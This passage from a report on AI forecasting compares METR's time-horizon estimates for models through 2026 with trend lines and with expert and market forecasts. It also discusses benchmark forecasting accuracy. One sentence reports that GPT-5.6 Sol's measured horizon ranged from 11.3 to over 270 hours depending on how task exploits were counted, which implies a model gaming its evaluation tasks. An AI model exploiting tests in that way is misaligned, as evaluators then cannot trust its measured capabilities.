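The medians for METR staff and the Manifold markets, and the markets' ranges, are interpolated from the published probabilities.

### Extending the trend from March 2025

METR's March 2025 paper gave a long-run doubling time of seven months and also mentioned a faster one of three to five months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the faster estimate was based on only six models. The table projects forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of one hour in February 2025, using doubling times of seven months and four months.

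| Model | Released | Seven-month line | Four-month line | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 13 min | 1 h 25 min | 2 h 1 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1 h 49 min | 2 h 50 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2 h 26 min | 4 h 45 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 h 17 min | 8 h | 11 h 59 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 4 h | 11 h 19 min | At least 16 h |
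| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 6 h 34 min | 27 h | About 40 h |

Every model scored above both lines, but only the seven-month line was clearly too low. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, well above the 3 hours 17 minutes on the seven-month line, and easily includes the 8 hours on the four-month line. The result also depends on the choice of tasks, since GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes on TH1 falls between the two lines.

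Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, fitted a trend to the leading models released before coding agents became available in February 2025, then compared it with eight later models. All eight had longer 50% horizons than the trend predicted, and the median model's horizon was 3.6 times as long as predicted.

They also projected when agents would reach a horizon of one working week. The trend since 2023, in which the horizon doubled every 129 days, gave December 2026, and the trend since 2019 gave November 2027. If GPT-6 Astra reached a working week in September 2026, the earlier date was about three months late. *AI Doubling Rate* started from 5 hours in November 2025 and, with a doubling every seven months, projected a 40-hour working week in August 2027.

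It is too early to judge the March 2025 paper's forecast for month-long tasks. *AI time horizons double every seven months, METR study shows* (2026) gives the forecast's range as 2027 to 2031. Malo and colleagues project that agents will reach month-long tasks in September 2027 on the faster trend (range April 2027 to February 2028) and in November 2028 on the slower one. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach 167 hours, or one working month, in spring 2027, near the start of the March 2025 paper's range.

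### How to judge the record

A single outcome is not enough to tell whether a forecaster's range was too narrow or too wide, and testing this takes many forecasts on different subjects. Cotra gave a 60% chance that the result would fall between 15 and 40 hours, so even a perfectly judged range would miss 40% of the time.

The forecasts in the tables are not independent, so counting them separately overstates the evidence. METR's staff, Cotra and Manifold's traders all predicted the same number. When agents improved faster than expected, all three forecasts were too low, but that is closer to one piece of evidence than three. The eight models in the backtest have the same problem, because successive models build on the same methods and one lasting improvement in training could lift them all above the trend. The chance of all eight landing above it would be 1 in 256 if each had an even and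 independent chance of doing so, but shared methods could make it higher.

Some outcomes are also hard to settle because the test changes. Shortly before GPT-5's release, Greenblatt predicted that it would have a horizon of 2 hours 45 minutes. That was slightly too high compared with METR's first result, 2 hours 17 minutes, but too low compared with the figure on TH1.1, 3 hours 34 minutes. The survey's OSWorld question is hard to settle for similar reasons. XLANG Lab repaired the tasks after people made their forecasts, and Epoch AI later raised the final score from 66.3% to 72.6%.

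Saturation makes the forecasts even harder to judge. In late 2025, METR's staff expected saturation and gave only about a 60% chance that METR would report a comparable horizon at the end of 2026. Results also depend on scoring rules. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how METR counted exploits, so Cotra's 24-hour forecast could have been too high or too low.

Even without exploits, the mix of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A model with an estimated horizon of 40 hours could therefore have a true horizon of 24 hours. By itself, the November result is weak evidence that Cotra's January median was wrong. The evidence against the seven-month line is much stronger, because that line gives less than 7 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

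Other forecasts have no suitable test. In 2026, Greenblatt expected that by the end of the year agents would have a 50% horizon of "years to decades" on large software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Epoch AI estimated that one program an agent rebuilt in MirrorCode would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks, so testing this forecast would require far longer tasks.

### People compared with straight lines

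Forecasts erred in both directions. In 2025, forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and underestimated scores on Cybench, and both of the benchmark forecasts in *AI 2027* were too high. Forecasts of the 50% horizon for 2026 were mostly too low until March, after which Cotra's revised forecast was too high. In the survey for 2025, participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between them and the others.

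On ordinary benchmarks, people's forecasts were more accurate than extending past trends in a straight line. The best OSWorld score rose from 12% in early 2024 to 24.5% at the end of the year, about 1.5 points a month. Continuing at that rate gives about 43% for the end of 2025, much further from the actual 72.6% than the survey's forecast of 60%. On SWE-bench Verified, extending the rise from 33.2% in August 2024 to 55% in December gives a score above 100%. Forecasters knew that scores often rise fastest in the middle of the range and slow down near the top.

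Time horizons have no upper limit, and how well forecasts of them compare with extrapolation depends on the trend chosen. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the end of 2026 gives a time horizon of about 9 hours if it doubles every seven months and about 45 hours if it doubles every four. Against a result of about 40 hours, the forecasts of 20 to 24 hours from METR's staff, Cotra and Manifold were much more accurate than the seven-month trend but less accurate than the four-month trend.

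The experts could not know in advance which pace would last, so it would be unfair to fault them for not using the four-month line. Cotra knew about both trends and chose a figure only slightly above the slower one. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also stayed close to the slower pace, even though METR had by then published its estimate of 131 days. So far, knowledge of AI has not clearly helped people predict time horizons more accurately than they could by extrapolating the recent trend.

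*METR Time Horizons* predicted early in 2026 that growth would probably slow that year or the next, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of companies' spending on computing power and could no longer grow so quickly. METR's November estimate of a doubling every 3.6 months shows no slowdown yet.
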